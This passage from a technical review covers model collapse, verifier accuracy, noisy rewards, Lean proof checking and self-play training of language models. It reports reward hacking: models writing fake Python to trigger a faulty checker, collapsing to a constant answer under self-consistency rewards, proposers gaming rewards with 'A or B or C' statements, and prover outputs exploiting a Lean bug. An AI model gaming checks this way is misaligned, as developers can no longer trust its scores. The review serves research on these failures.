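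$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}(1-\alpha)^{2(N-1-k)}\,\varepsilon_k^2$$

where $\varepsilon_k^2$ is the error that training adds in round $k$. An error from $m$ rounds ago therefore counts only $(1-\alpha)^{2m}$ as much as a new one. With 10% fresh data, about 12% of an error's effect remains after ten rounds. With 50%, about a millionth does.

If every round adds the same error, the accumulated error approaches a limit of about 5.3 times a single round's error with 10% fresh data, 1.3 times with 50%, and 1.01 times with 90%. Khelifa and colleagues ran 20 generations on an artificial dataset with several clusters. The clusters gradually dissolved with 10% fresh data, spread somewhat but kept their structure with 50%, and stayed stable with 90%.

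The output spread out in that experiment but shrank in the Gaussian example, so collapse doesn't always mean less variety. Old errors also fade if new real data keep arriving, at least under the conditions the theory covers. Those conditions are demanding, because estimating a complicated distribution accurately enough may take a huge number of samples. Xie and Hu write that recovery from collapse is nearly impossible, and Shumailov and colleagues call the defects irreversible in their abstract, but that applies to information lost in a closed loop.

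In practice, models also learn from one another. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network with an arrow from each model to any model that trains on its output. Some points in the network are stable sources, such as a supply of real data or a model that never changes. In their theory, whether a model collapses depends on the pattern of arrows.

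Suppose model A trains on a stable source and model B trains only on A's output. Neither collapses, even though B never trains on real data. Model C trains only on its own output and does collapse. Model D trains on both a stable source and C's output, and it also collapses, because C's growing errors keep entering its training data. One good source doesn't offset a bad one, so a developer needs to know where every source's own training data comes from.

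Wu and colleagues also mention an earlier result in which every model learns from all the others, which can improve their performance but makes them behave more alike. If models do become more alike, swapping separately trained systems could be a weaker test, because the systems may share blind spots. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that variety among models reduces the gradual narrowing of ideas, which supports keeping them different.

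### Synthetic text in pretraining

Commercial developers care most about the effect of mixing synthetic text into pretraining data. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues pretrained language models with different shares of synthetic text and found that performance tended to fall as the share rose. The harm appeared without many generations of retraining, and it matched in direction the results of Dohmatob and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments.

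Shabgahi and colleagues tested several generations, but they fine-tuned models, including the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, instead of pretraining them. At each of six stages, the latest model regenerated the whole previous dataset, and the researchers added a fixed amount of new human text. The human share fell from 100% to 50%, then 33%, and eventually about 15%. They did not reliably see collapse with fewer than six stages.

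This procedure is harsher than accumulation because the model also rewrites the older human text. It may be realistic for a developer who repeatedly paraphrases the same collection and keeps only the latest version, but it represents the web poorly, since most of the original pages remain online.

The researchers noticed that a fine-tuned model is much more confident about text it wrote itself than about other unseen text. To counter this, they ignore every token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold, so training concentrates on less predictable ones. They report that models can then train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse begins. The method slows the loss of rare patterns that are still in the data, but it can't restore ones that have disappeared.

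Laboratory practice is far from full replacement, in which the share of real data drops to zero after the first generation. In March 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that leading companies keep their old pretraining data, add new data, and filter the collection more carefully over time. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model, 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third. Leading laboratories also hold large collections of human text that they can return to if the web gets worse.

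Synthetic text on the web is therefore unlikely to make future models useless, as Schaeffer and colleagues also conclude. But accumulation experiments don't match practice exactly either, because they usually keep all the original data, while laboratories filter theirs. A filter that selects for typical, well-written text could remove rare material, as cautious sampling does. Filtering can also help, since *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* finds that an external verifier prevents collapse by adding information the model lacks.

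Companies come closest to training a model on its own output during reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. Rewards determine which outputs the model learns from, so any loss of variety has a different cause than in pretraining. For pretraining, the more realistic concern is that models will keep improving on average while getting worse at rare subjects, uncommon languages and unusual ways of writing. Developers can check for this by keeping a separate test set of rare human-written material and tracking the model's score on it apart from the overall average.

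## What a verifier adds, from noisy filters to proof checkers

In the collapse experiments, models trained on the unfiltered output of earlier models. A verifier filters that output before training. If it rejects a larger share of the bad outputs than of the good ones, the next model trains on better answers than the last one usually gave, and performance can improve. How far it improves depends mostly on which mistakes get past the verifier.

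### What one verdict is worth

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 right. The verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, which gives 270 right answers and 140 wrong ones. Of these 410, 66% are right. If the next model learns to give right answers 66% of the time, and the same verifier filters its output, about 90% of the accepted answers will be right.

In general, let $p$ be the share of right answers before filtering, $p'$ the share afterwards, $a$ the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

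$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $a/b$ is 4.5, so each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 4.5. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate leaves the odds unchanged, however strict it is.

One can also measure the external signal directly, in bits of information. A fair coin toss carries one bit. Learning for certain whether a given answer among the first 1,000 is right would provide 0.88 bits, and a verdict from this verifier provides 0.33. Each verdict carries little information, but a training run can collect millions of them.

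The calculation assumes that the verifier's errors are random, so a mistake that gets through once will probably be caught the next time. Suppose instead that 140 of the 700 wrong answers contain the same mistake, such as a dropped minus sign, and that the verifier always misses this mistake but catches all the others. It still accepts 20% of the wrong answers in the first round, so its error rates look the same.

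| Round of filtering | Right answers, random errors | Right answers, one mistake always accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 90% | 63% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 61% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 43% |

After the first round, every remaining wrong answer contains the dropped minus sign. The verifier accepts all of them but still only 90% of the right answers, so each further round makes the mistake more common. If the verifier accepted every right answer, the mistake would stay equally common, but filtering would never remove it.

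### When the model checks itself

If the model being trained is also the verifier, no information enters from outside, so it isn't obvious why filtering should help. The usual argument is that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure this with the generation–verification gap, which is the accuracy of a model's answers after filtering minus their accuracy before. In the example above, the gap is 36 percentage points.

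In one study, researchers sampled 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had a model score each answer. When the largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, scored its own answers, filtering by any one of three scoring prompts raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.5 points. Keeping only answers that passed all three raised it by 3.65 points. With nearly every method, small models such as Llama-2 7B gained nothing.

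The gap also depended on the task. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model was right 41% of the time, and filtering raised this by less than 0.3 percentage points. To check a trivia answer, the model needs the same fact it needed to produce it. Small sudoku puzzles are much easier to check than to solve, and filtering raised the same model's accuracy on them from about 9% to 26%. Smaller models gained almost nothing on sudoku because even checking a solution was too hard for them.

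Song and colleagues then trained models on their own filtered answers. The gap shrank to almost zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. Single answers became more accurate, but the chance of getting at least one right answer in many attempts at a question fell. The researchers suggest that the models failed to recognise some rare correct answers. These models date from 2024. Today's probably check their own work much better, since the gap, relative to the room for improvement, grew with pretraining compute.

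Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain where such gains come from. Self-training can't create information that the model lacks, but it can make existing information easier to use. They call this sharpening, which means shifting a model towards the answers it scores most highly itself:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_y\; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is a possible answer, and $r_{\text{self}}$ is the model's own score for that answer. In the simplest version, the score is the log probability the model gives the whole answer.

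A model may not produce its most probable answer, even if it picks the likeliest word at each step. Suppose 60% of its answers begin one way and split evenly among three endings, while the other 40% begin another way and all end the same. Picking the likeliest word at each step then gives an answer with a probability of 20%, although another has a probability of 40%. Finding the most probable answer can be extremely hard when there are many possible continuations, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy. In experiments with seven models and six tasks, drawing 50 answers and keeping the most probable one often beat picking the likeliest word at each step.

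Sharpening works only if the model produces good answers often enough for sampling to find them. If the right answer has a probability of 0.1%, 50 samples will include it only about 5% of the time. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that an algorithm can, in theory, get around this limit by deliberately exploring unusual answers.

Sharpening also makes a model more consistent on questions where its most likely answer is wrong. Rewarding agreement with the majority of the model's own answers has the same weakness. Hwang and Hwang (2026) prove in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* that exploration that treats all answers alike can keep the right answer available but can't correct a wrong majority.

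### Reinforcement learning with noisy rewards

Reinforcement learning uses verdicts as rewards instead of discarding the rejected answers, but the condition for learning is the same. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, express it with a quantity called Youden's index,

$$J = a - b$$

which is the difference between the shares of right and wrong answers that the verifier accepts. For the example verifier, $J$ is 0.7. In their simplest model, the share of wrong answers $w$ changes at the rate

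$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear. If it is zero, training has no direction, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Noise therefore changes the speed of learning but not its destination, as long as $J$ stays above zero. When $w = 1$, the rate is zero even with a perfect verifier, so complete blind spots persist here too.

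Researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped some of the test results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 other problems.

| $J$ | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
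| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |

The row with $J = 0.7$ has the same error rates as the example verifier, and the model still made almost three quarters of the progress it made with perfect rewards. Accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting right ones at the same $J$. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment does not show whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

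Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's final mathematics score only from 75.9% to 72.0%, but a Llama model collapsed at 30%.

All these flips were random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) instead added consistent faults to an exact checker in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With the exact checker, accuracy reached 85.6%. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

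Both words earned a reward every time. The model could write "Certainly" and then do the arithmetic as before, but to earn the "python" reward, it wrote imitation Python code and made up the output. Training therefore reinforced a way of answering that is usually wrong.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed training. A checker that accepted answers within a set distance above or below the correct number caused learning to level off. One that accepted near misses on only one side made fewer errors at first but led to worse results, because it pushed the model to err in that direction.

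Consistent false rejections were less harmful, as were the false rejections in the table above. When the checker rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept learning.

Egashira and colleagues also found that using the exact checker for one training step in ten prevented most of the levelling off. Preventing collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the models usually kept the rewarded habit alongside correct reasoning. These results are encouraging for developers who have an accurate but resource-intensive checker, though the experiment covered only simple arithmetic.

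### How accurate are real verifiers?

The next table uses error rates collected by Gupta and Joshi. The last column applies the filtering formula to a model that starts out right 30% of the time.

| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $J$ | Right after one filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that compares final answers | 89.6% | 0% | 0.90 | 100% |
| Language model as judge | 83.8% | 33.6% | 0.50 | 52% |
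| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model | 60.8% | 2.0% | 0.59 | 93% |

The reward model has a lower $J$ than the example verifier but produces much cleaner data, 93% correct compared with 66%. How well a verifier filters depends on the ratio $a/b$, while the speed of reinforcement learning depends largely on the difference $a-b$. A verifier that rejects many good answers can therefore be an excellent filter, provided the model can generate enough answers and the rejected good ones are not all of one kind.

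Comparison rules fail mainly by rejecting correct answers written in a different form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of mathematically equivalent rewrites of the correct answer.

A verifier's error rates can also change as the learner improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Song and colleagues found that the gap shrank as the answering model got stronger when the verifier stayed the same. The example's assumption that the verifier has the same error rates in every round is therefore optimistic.

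### Converging on the verifier's own estimate

Consistent errors also limit a loop that at first improves. Yi, Liu and colleagues work out how in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, using linear regression. As in the earlier regression experiments, a learner tries to estimate the true weights $\theta^\star$ that connect some inputs $x$ to a result $y$. The verifier has its own estimate $\theta_c$ and accepts an example if

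$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c$$

which means that $y$ is close enough to the verifier's prediction. The constant $r$ sets how strict the verifier is, and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. The learner never sees $\theta_c$, only whether the verifier accepts each example. It first fits the weights to a small set of real data. It then generates new examples, keeps the accepted ones, fits new weights to those alone, and repeats.

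Filtering reduces the random error from the small real dataset, because it removes examples far from the verifier's estimate. But it also pulls the learner towards that estimate, which adds a consistent error if the verifier is biased. The first round helps when the reduction in random error is larger than the added bias and the learner has generated enough examples.

Over many rounds, the pull towards the verifier dominates. Yi and colleagues prove that if the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the weights converge to $\theta_c$ wherever they started. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit.

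In an invented case with one weight, the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 10.5, and the learner starts at 9.8. Each round moves the learner 20% of the remaining distance toward the verifier's estimate. The learner's error falls from 0.20 to 0.06 and then 0.05, but rises to 0.14 in the third round and eventually approaches 0.5. Stopping after two rounds would have been best, but identifying that point requires information about the true value beyond the verifier's verdicts.

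Yi and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. The verifier was a second network, trained to tell real digits from generated ones. For each digit, it kept the 10% of images that looked most real. The best verifier had trained on 60,000 real images.

With this verifier, the generated digits improved quickly and then levelled off. The researchers measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower when they are more alike. After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.17, not far from the 17.56 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images. Without a verifier, quality declined severely. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, quality levelled off earlier or declined.

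The improvement came partly from the verifier's training data, a dataset 120 times as large as the generator's 500 images. The verifier's verdicts passed some of that information to the generator. The researchers attribute the remaining difference in quality to the generator's first 500 images, which limited its variety, and to the verifier, which disproportionately rejected kinds of digits that were harder to generate.

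They also tested a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, on news summaries. After initial training on an eighth of the dataset, the model summarised the training articles. The verifier kept the eighth of the summaries that shared the most words with human-written summaries of the same articles, and the model then trained on those. Over 15 rounds, its score on test articles rose and then levelled off, while a model trained on unfiltered summaries showed no clear improvement. Because the verifier relied on human summaries, the experiment shows the value of an external signal, not that the model could judge its own summaries.

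### Proof checkers and AlphaProof

An exact checker is the best case for building robust competence through self-generated training, because it has no bias that could lead the learner away from the truth. Lean, the formal language AlphaProof uses, provides such a checker for mathematics.

Proving a theorem in Lean is somewhat like playing a single-player game. Lean displays what remains to be proved, and the prover proposes a step. Lean either rejects the step or updates the display, and the proof is complete when nothing remains. Because the positions, moves and endings are clear, DeepMind could adapt AlphaZero's approach to proving theorems in Lean, as *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes.

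There were far too few problems written in Lean to train on. According to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper, a system based on Google's Gemini model translated about one million problems from ordinary language into the 80 million formal statements used to train AlphaProof. With so many versions of each problem, they can't all be exact translations, but this hardly matters for practice, because a mistranslated statement is still a definite mathematical claim and Lean checks a proof of it just as strictly. People wrote the original problems, another model translated them, AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning to prove the resulting statements, and Lean checked the proofs.

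AlphaProof can also practise for a difficult problem by generating many variants of it and learning from them before solving the original, as Particle.news explains in *Nature Publishes AlphaProof*. This helps with the coverage problem that affected AlphaZero in the chess puzzles, because the practice is tailored to the problem being solved. The KataGo networks were frozen, so they could not learn this way.

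Google DeepMind (2024) tested two of its programs, AlphaProof and the geometry program AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Together they solved four of the six, a score that Nature Asia describes as equivalent to a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest. Because the problems were new, the result is good evidence that AlphaProof's ability extended beyond its training problems.

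Go programs also learn from an exact verifier, but KataGo can still misjudge a ring of stones, and the verifier exposes the error only after it has lost the stones. With AlphaProof, Lean can reject a wrong proof before anyone relies on it, and AlphaProof can try again. A blind spot in its network therefore usually results in an unsolved problem rather than a false proof. The prover and checker are robust together, but the prover alone may be quite brittle.

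### The mathematics of 2026

More recent systems have used this combination on research problems. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

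OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). A proof checker such as Lean would reject a proof step with a wrong sign, so an error like this could survive a complete check only if it was in the formal statement.

In December, Google DeepMind posted two papers in number theory. One proves a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of objects called class groups. A team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A computer checked the main theorems, as Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026).

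These results show that AI systems can produce correct mathematics far harder than textbook exercises. They are weaker evidence about self-generated training, because little is public about how much of either model's training data was self-generated. Both models also learned from a great deal of human writing. Their success may come from practice with checked answers, better pretraining, or the computation spent on each problem, and the published results do not separate these causes.

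### What a checker leaves unchecked

Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined five collections of Lean problems used to test AI provers. The 13 versions examined contain about 10,000 problems, including many duplicates. The researchers' software flagged 4,833 possible defects and could automatically demonstrate the fault in 398 of them.

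Some defects in formal statements come from Lean's conventions. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, and it assigns a value to division by zero, so a formula can look right but mean something else. Other statements leave out a necessary condition or include conditions that contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover can prove such a theorem without doing the intended mathematics.

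Such faults can be hard to notice. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement that seemed faithful when translated back into ordinary language, even though two of its conditions contradicted each other. The project now replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the conditions are probably contradictory.

Another approach is to look deliberately for errors in the formal version. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) relied on published results, which the researchers stated in Lean. They had an AI agent spend several hours looking for false results among them or trying to prove something stronger than the researchers thought possible. The agent failed to prove the stronger theorem but found that two of the published sources contained false claims. The researchers then proved the results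 they relied on in Lean, one by one, though even this confirms only the formal versions.

Proof-checking software can have bugs too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let a command report success without a properly checked proof. At least three reported proofs from the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. Lean's developers have since fixed this bug, but training against a checker rewards a system for exploiting any others that remain.

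Translation can also turn an exact checker into a noisy one. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates a model's answers into Lean and then tries to prove them. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepts are right.

Program tests have a more basic limit, because they check only a few inputs and can't rule out errors on the rest. When researchers gave HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, models' scores fell by up to 19–29%. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, an automated attacker found a code change known to be wrong that still passed the tests.

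Incomplete tests don't always spoil training. Gupta and Joshi report one experiment in which such tests raised a model's training reward by about eight points but hardly changed its accuracy on other problems, and the model did not exploit the tests more as training went on. A fault that the model can learn to trigger is more dangerous, as in the "python" experiment.

A developer also can't make up for weak tests by generating more programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites earlier work on systems that keep generating programs until one passes. Wrong programs that pass limit these systems' accuracy, no matter how much computing power they use. The example verifier has the same limit. If a model that is right 30% of the time keeps answering until the verifier accepts, its final answer is right 66% of the time, however many attempts it makes.

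Even a perfect record of accepted proofs is weak evidence of reliability elsewhere. OpenAI's 372 problems are the ones on which its model made progress, so we can't tell from them whether the thousands of others included whole classes of problem that it always fails. According to Nature Asia, AlphaProof's developers also acknowledge its limitations on other kinds of difficult problem. A general-purpose model may write flawless Lean proofs and still give confident wrong answers about medicine or history, where no exact checker can reject them.

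## Language models that pose and solve their own problems

A checker such as Lean or Python can verify answers, but training also requires problems, which in most training sets come from people. In language-model self-play, the model writes its own problems, usually acting as both proposer and solver with a different prompt for each role. Bad problems can then ruin training even when the checker makes no mistakes.

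### Rewards for setting a good problem

Zhao and colleagues use three types of puzzle in Absolute Zero. The solver has to predict a program's output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits given inputs and outputs. The proposer's prompt includes the type of puzzle, a few of the model's own earlier puzzles and an instruction to produce something different.

The solver attempts each new puzzle several times. If $\bar{s}$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

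$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{s} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{s} = 1\\ 1-\bar{s} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a puzzle that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and 0.125 for one that it gets right seven times. The proposer therefore learns to write puzzles that the solver can only just solve, and these get harder as the solver improves.

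R-Zero, in which a model writes mathematics questions without a Python check, uses a different reward. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives it as $1 - 2\,|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}|$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one. The proposer earns 1 if five answers in ten match and 0.2 if nine do. It also loses some reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Because $\hat{p}$ measures agreement rather than correctness, a badly worded question can earn as much as a hard one.

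R-Zero uses the solver's most common answer to each question as its answer key. Huang and colleagues found that this key became less accurate over the rounds, as the questions got harder. The filter contributes to the problem because it discards questions as too easy when nearly all the solver's answers agree, which is when the majority answer is most reliable. R-Zero trains the solver on questions where its answers are split.

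Both loops nevertheless improve test scores. Zhao and colleagues report average gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Their two 7-billion-parameter models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, although they were trained only on code. Wang and colleagues ran both loops on the same two starting models and tested the resulting models on seven mathematics benchmarks and three general ones.

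| Average score (%) | 4B model, mathematics | 4B model, all ten | 8B model, mathematics | 8B model, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 42.6 | 36.3 | 49.3 | 43.3 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.5 | 41.4 | 52.7 | 47.2 |
| R-Zero | 48.9 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.3 |

R-Zero did better despite its unreliable answer key, perhaps because it trains directly on mathematics. But its gains were uneven, and the smaller model's score on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, fell from 6.4% to 4.1%.

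Despite the "zero data" label, the results depend a good deal on the pretrained model the loop starts from. In one of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, a model specialised in code started 3.6 points behind its general-purpose counterpart in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead after the same kind of self-play. Larger models also gained more. These results suggest that self-play partly draws out abilities the model already had from pretraining. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) moves further from zero data by showing R-Zero's proposer a few human-written examples and adding human problems to the solver's practice.

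### Agreement in place of truth

In R-Zero, the model produces both the questions and the answer key, so it is hard to tell which causes a failure. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) kept human-written questions and replaced only the answer key. Their model answers each question 32 times and is trained with a self-consistency reward, which gives an answer 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

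Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained without the correct answers on three separate collections of mathematics problems, then tested on other contests. At its peak, its accuracy was about double what it had been at the start. On two of the collections, the result matched training with the correct answers. The third, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems, mostly from a competition-training website. There the model reached about 75% of the final performance of training with correct answers, peaking after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsing. By step 1,200, it answered every question with a few meaningless tokens and the number 1.

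The reward formula explains why this can happen. Let $q(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives the final answer $a$ to question $x$. With many samples per question, the average reward is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_a\, q(a \mid x)\right]$$

This formula does not include the correct answer. A model gets the maximum reward of 1 by always giving the same answer to the same question, so a model that answers "1" to everything scores as well as one that is always right. A model that is right 60% of the time on every question has an average reward of 0.6, and it could raise this to 1 by answering "1" every time.

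Training helps at first because the starting model's most common answer is often right, so becoming more consistent also makes the model more accurate. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that hard questions cause the collapse sooner because learning to solve them is harder than learning to repeat one answer.

The same reward can also be harmless. When the researchers trained the model on just the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, it settled on one answer per problem and its accuracy stayed high. They think its answers to each problem soon agreed, leaving no more reward to gain. A large collection keeps supplying questions on which the model's answers still differ, so the model can always gain more reward from a shortcut that works for all of them.

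Two changes prevented the collapse for as long as the experiments ran. One was taking the majority answers from a frozen copy of the starting model. Answering "1" to everything then earns a reward only on questions where the frozen copy's majority answer was also "1". The model performed about as well as it did with continually updated answers.

The other was to train on only the easiest third of DAPO. After three passes through these problems, the model had not collapsed, and it did about as well as one trained on all of DAPO with correct answers. The researchers could also identify easy problems without correct answers, by picking those on which the starting model's answers agreed most often. They warn that longer training could still cause a collapse. This result is a problem for self-play, which rewards the proposer more for harder problems, because a self-consistency reward seems safer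 with easy ones.

### Which problems enter the training set

A proposer can also write problems that have no definite answer. A data gate is the rule that decides which self-generated items may enter the training set. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the gate matters in a loop like Absolute Zero, where the solver predicts a Python program's output. The gate runs each program twice and admits it only if both runs finish without an error and give the same output. With the gate off, everything in a readable format enters.

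The researchers also varied the rewards. They rewarded the solver either for matching Python's output or for agreeing with its own other answers. They rewarded the proposer more when the solver failed, judging failure either by Python's output or by the output the proposer had claimed. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base in seven of the eight possible combinations.

A repeat of the experiment used an artificial language with 15 operations to rule out quirks of Python. Every valid expression in this language evaluates to exactly one whole number, and the model could not have seen the language in pretraining. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the artificial language.

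| Data gate | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claim | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claim | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
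| Off | True output | Self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Own claim | Self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the solver learned in every run with the gate. Every run without it collapsed, even when Python checked the solver's answers. The cause of the collapse depended on the solver's reward. With the self-consistency reward, the solver's answers to a problem soon all agreed and were nearly all wrong. When Python checked the answers, the training set filled up with programs whose output depends on chance or on how Python displays decimals. The "true" output of such a program is partly arbitrary, so the solver learned very little from the reward.

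The artificial language separates these causes because its programs cannot have ambiguous outputs. The solvers with checked answers stayed close to their starting accuracy there, but those with a self-consistency reward still got worse, so ambiguous programs can't be the whole explanation for their collapse. Each run had only 150 test problems in this language, so the gains from 0.53 to about 0.6 may be partly luck, but the self-consistency solvers' fall to 0.18 is far too large to be explained by luck.

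Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough to keep self-play stable whatever the reward. Shafayat and colleagues' results suggest that this conclusion is too strong. The problems in DAPO came from people and had definite answers, which is what a gate is meant to ensure, but the model still collapsed. Even with a gate, a constant answer earns the maximum self-consistency reward. Pu and colleagues' gated runs may have stayed stable because predicting a program's output is fairly easy for their model, or because the runs lasted at most 700 steps with small batches.

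The gated runs also used an external signal. Even when neither reward used the true output, Python still filtered which programs the model could learn from. This filter gives little information about each program and none about whether the solver's answer is right, but training failed badly without it.

Surprisingly, with the gate off and the solver rewarded for self-consistency, the Python run collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers could more easily agree. The effect may not be general, since in the artificial language the run with true outputs ended with higher accuracy (0.38 compared with 0.18).

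### A gate that leaks

Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of the failed programs (the leak rate) through the gate, using the self-consistency reward and the proposer's own claims. At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between the solver's self-consistency and its true accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while its accuracy on test problems of the same kind fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but it was 0.004 at 40%.

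A broader score, which averages several kinds of task, showed the problem much less clearly. It fell below 0.313, its value before training, only at a leak rate of 70%. But nearly all the benefit of training had already gone at 40%, where the score was 0.329, compared with 0.619 without a leak.

Moderate random errors in a verifier mostly slow learning when the set of questions is fixed. In self-play, errors in the gate that filters problems do more harm, probably because the problems it wrongly admits also affect what the proposer writes next. The comparison is loose, though, since a gate checks problems and a verifier checks answers.

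In another run, the researchers kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. By step 450, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the run with a strict gate throughout. Oddly, the late leak did more damage than the same leak from the start. Results probably vary a good deal from run to run, so the exact thresholds in the sweep may not be reliable.

### When the problem-writer degenerates

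Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found that the proposer can degenerate even with Lean's exact checker. They started with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write Lean proofs, and tried to solve as many problems as possible from a fixed set of 3,323 in Lean. Software had translated most of these from human-written mathematics problems.

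In each round, the solver makes eight attempts at every problem. For each problem still unsolved, the proposer writes a simpler, related one for the solver to practise on. In one version of the experiment, the proposer's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, and was zero for impossible problems and the easiest 30% of each batch.

After about four million attempts, this proposer was writing long statements of the form "A or B or C". More than 80% of its problems had this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the original ones, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. Proving such a statement requires proving only one of its parts. These statements probably earn this reward well because the extra parts often distract the solver, but it still sometimes finds a proof. The solver had more solvable problems to train on than before, but training on them did not help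 it solve more of the original problems.

Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the guide, which scores each new problem. It rates relevance to the unsolved problem from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and unnecessary assumptions as 0 or 1. The score is

$$\max\left(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2-\text{complexity}) + (1-\text{redundancy})\right)$$

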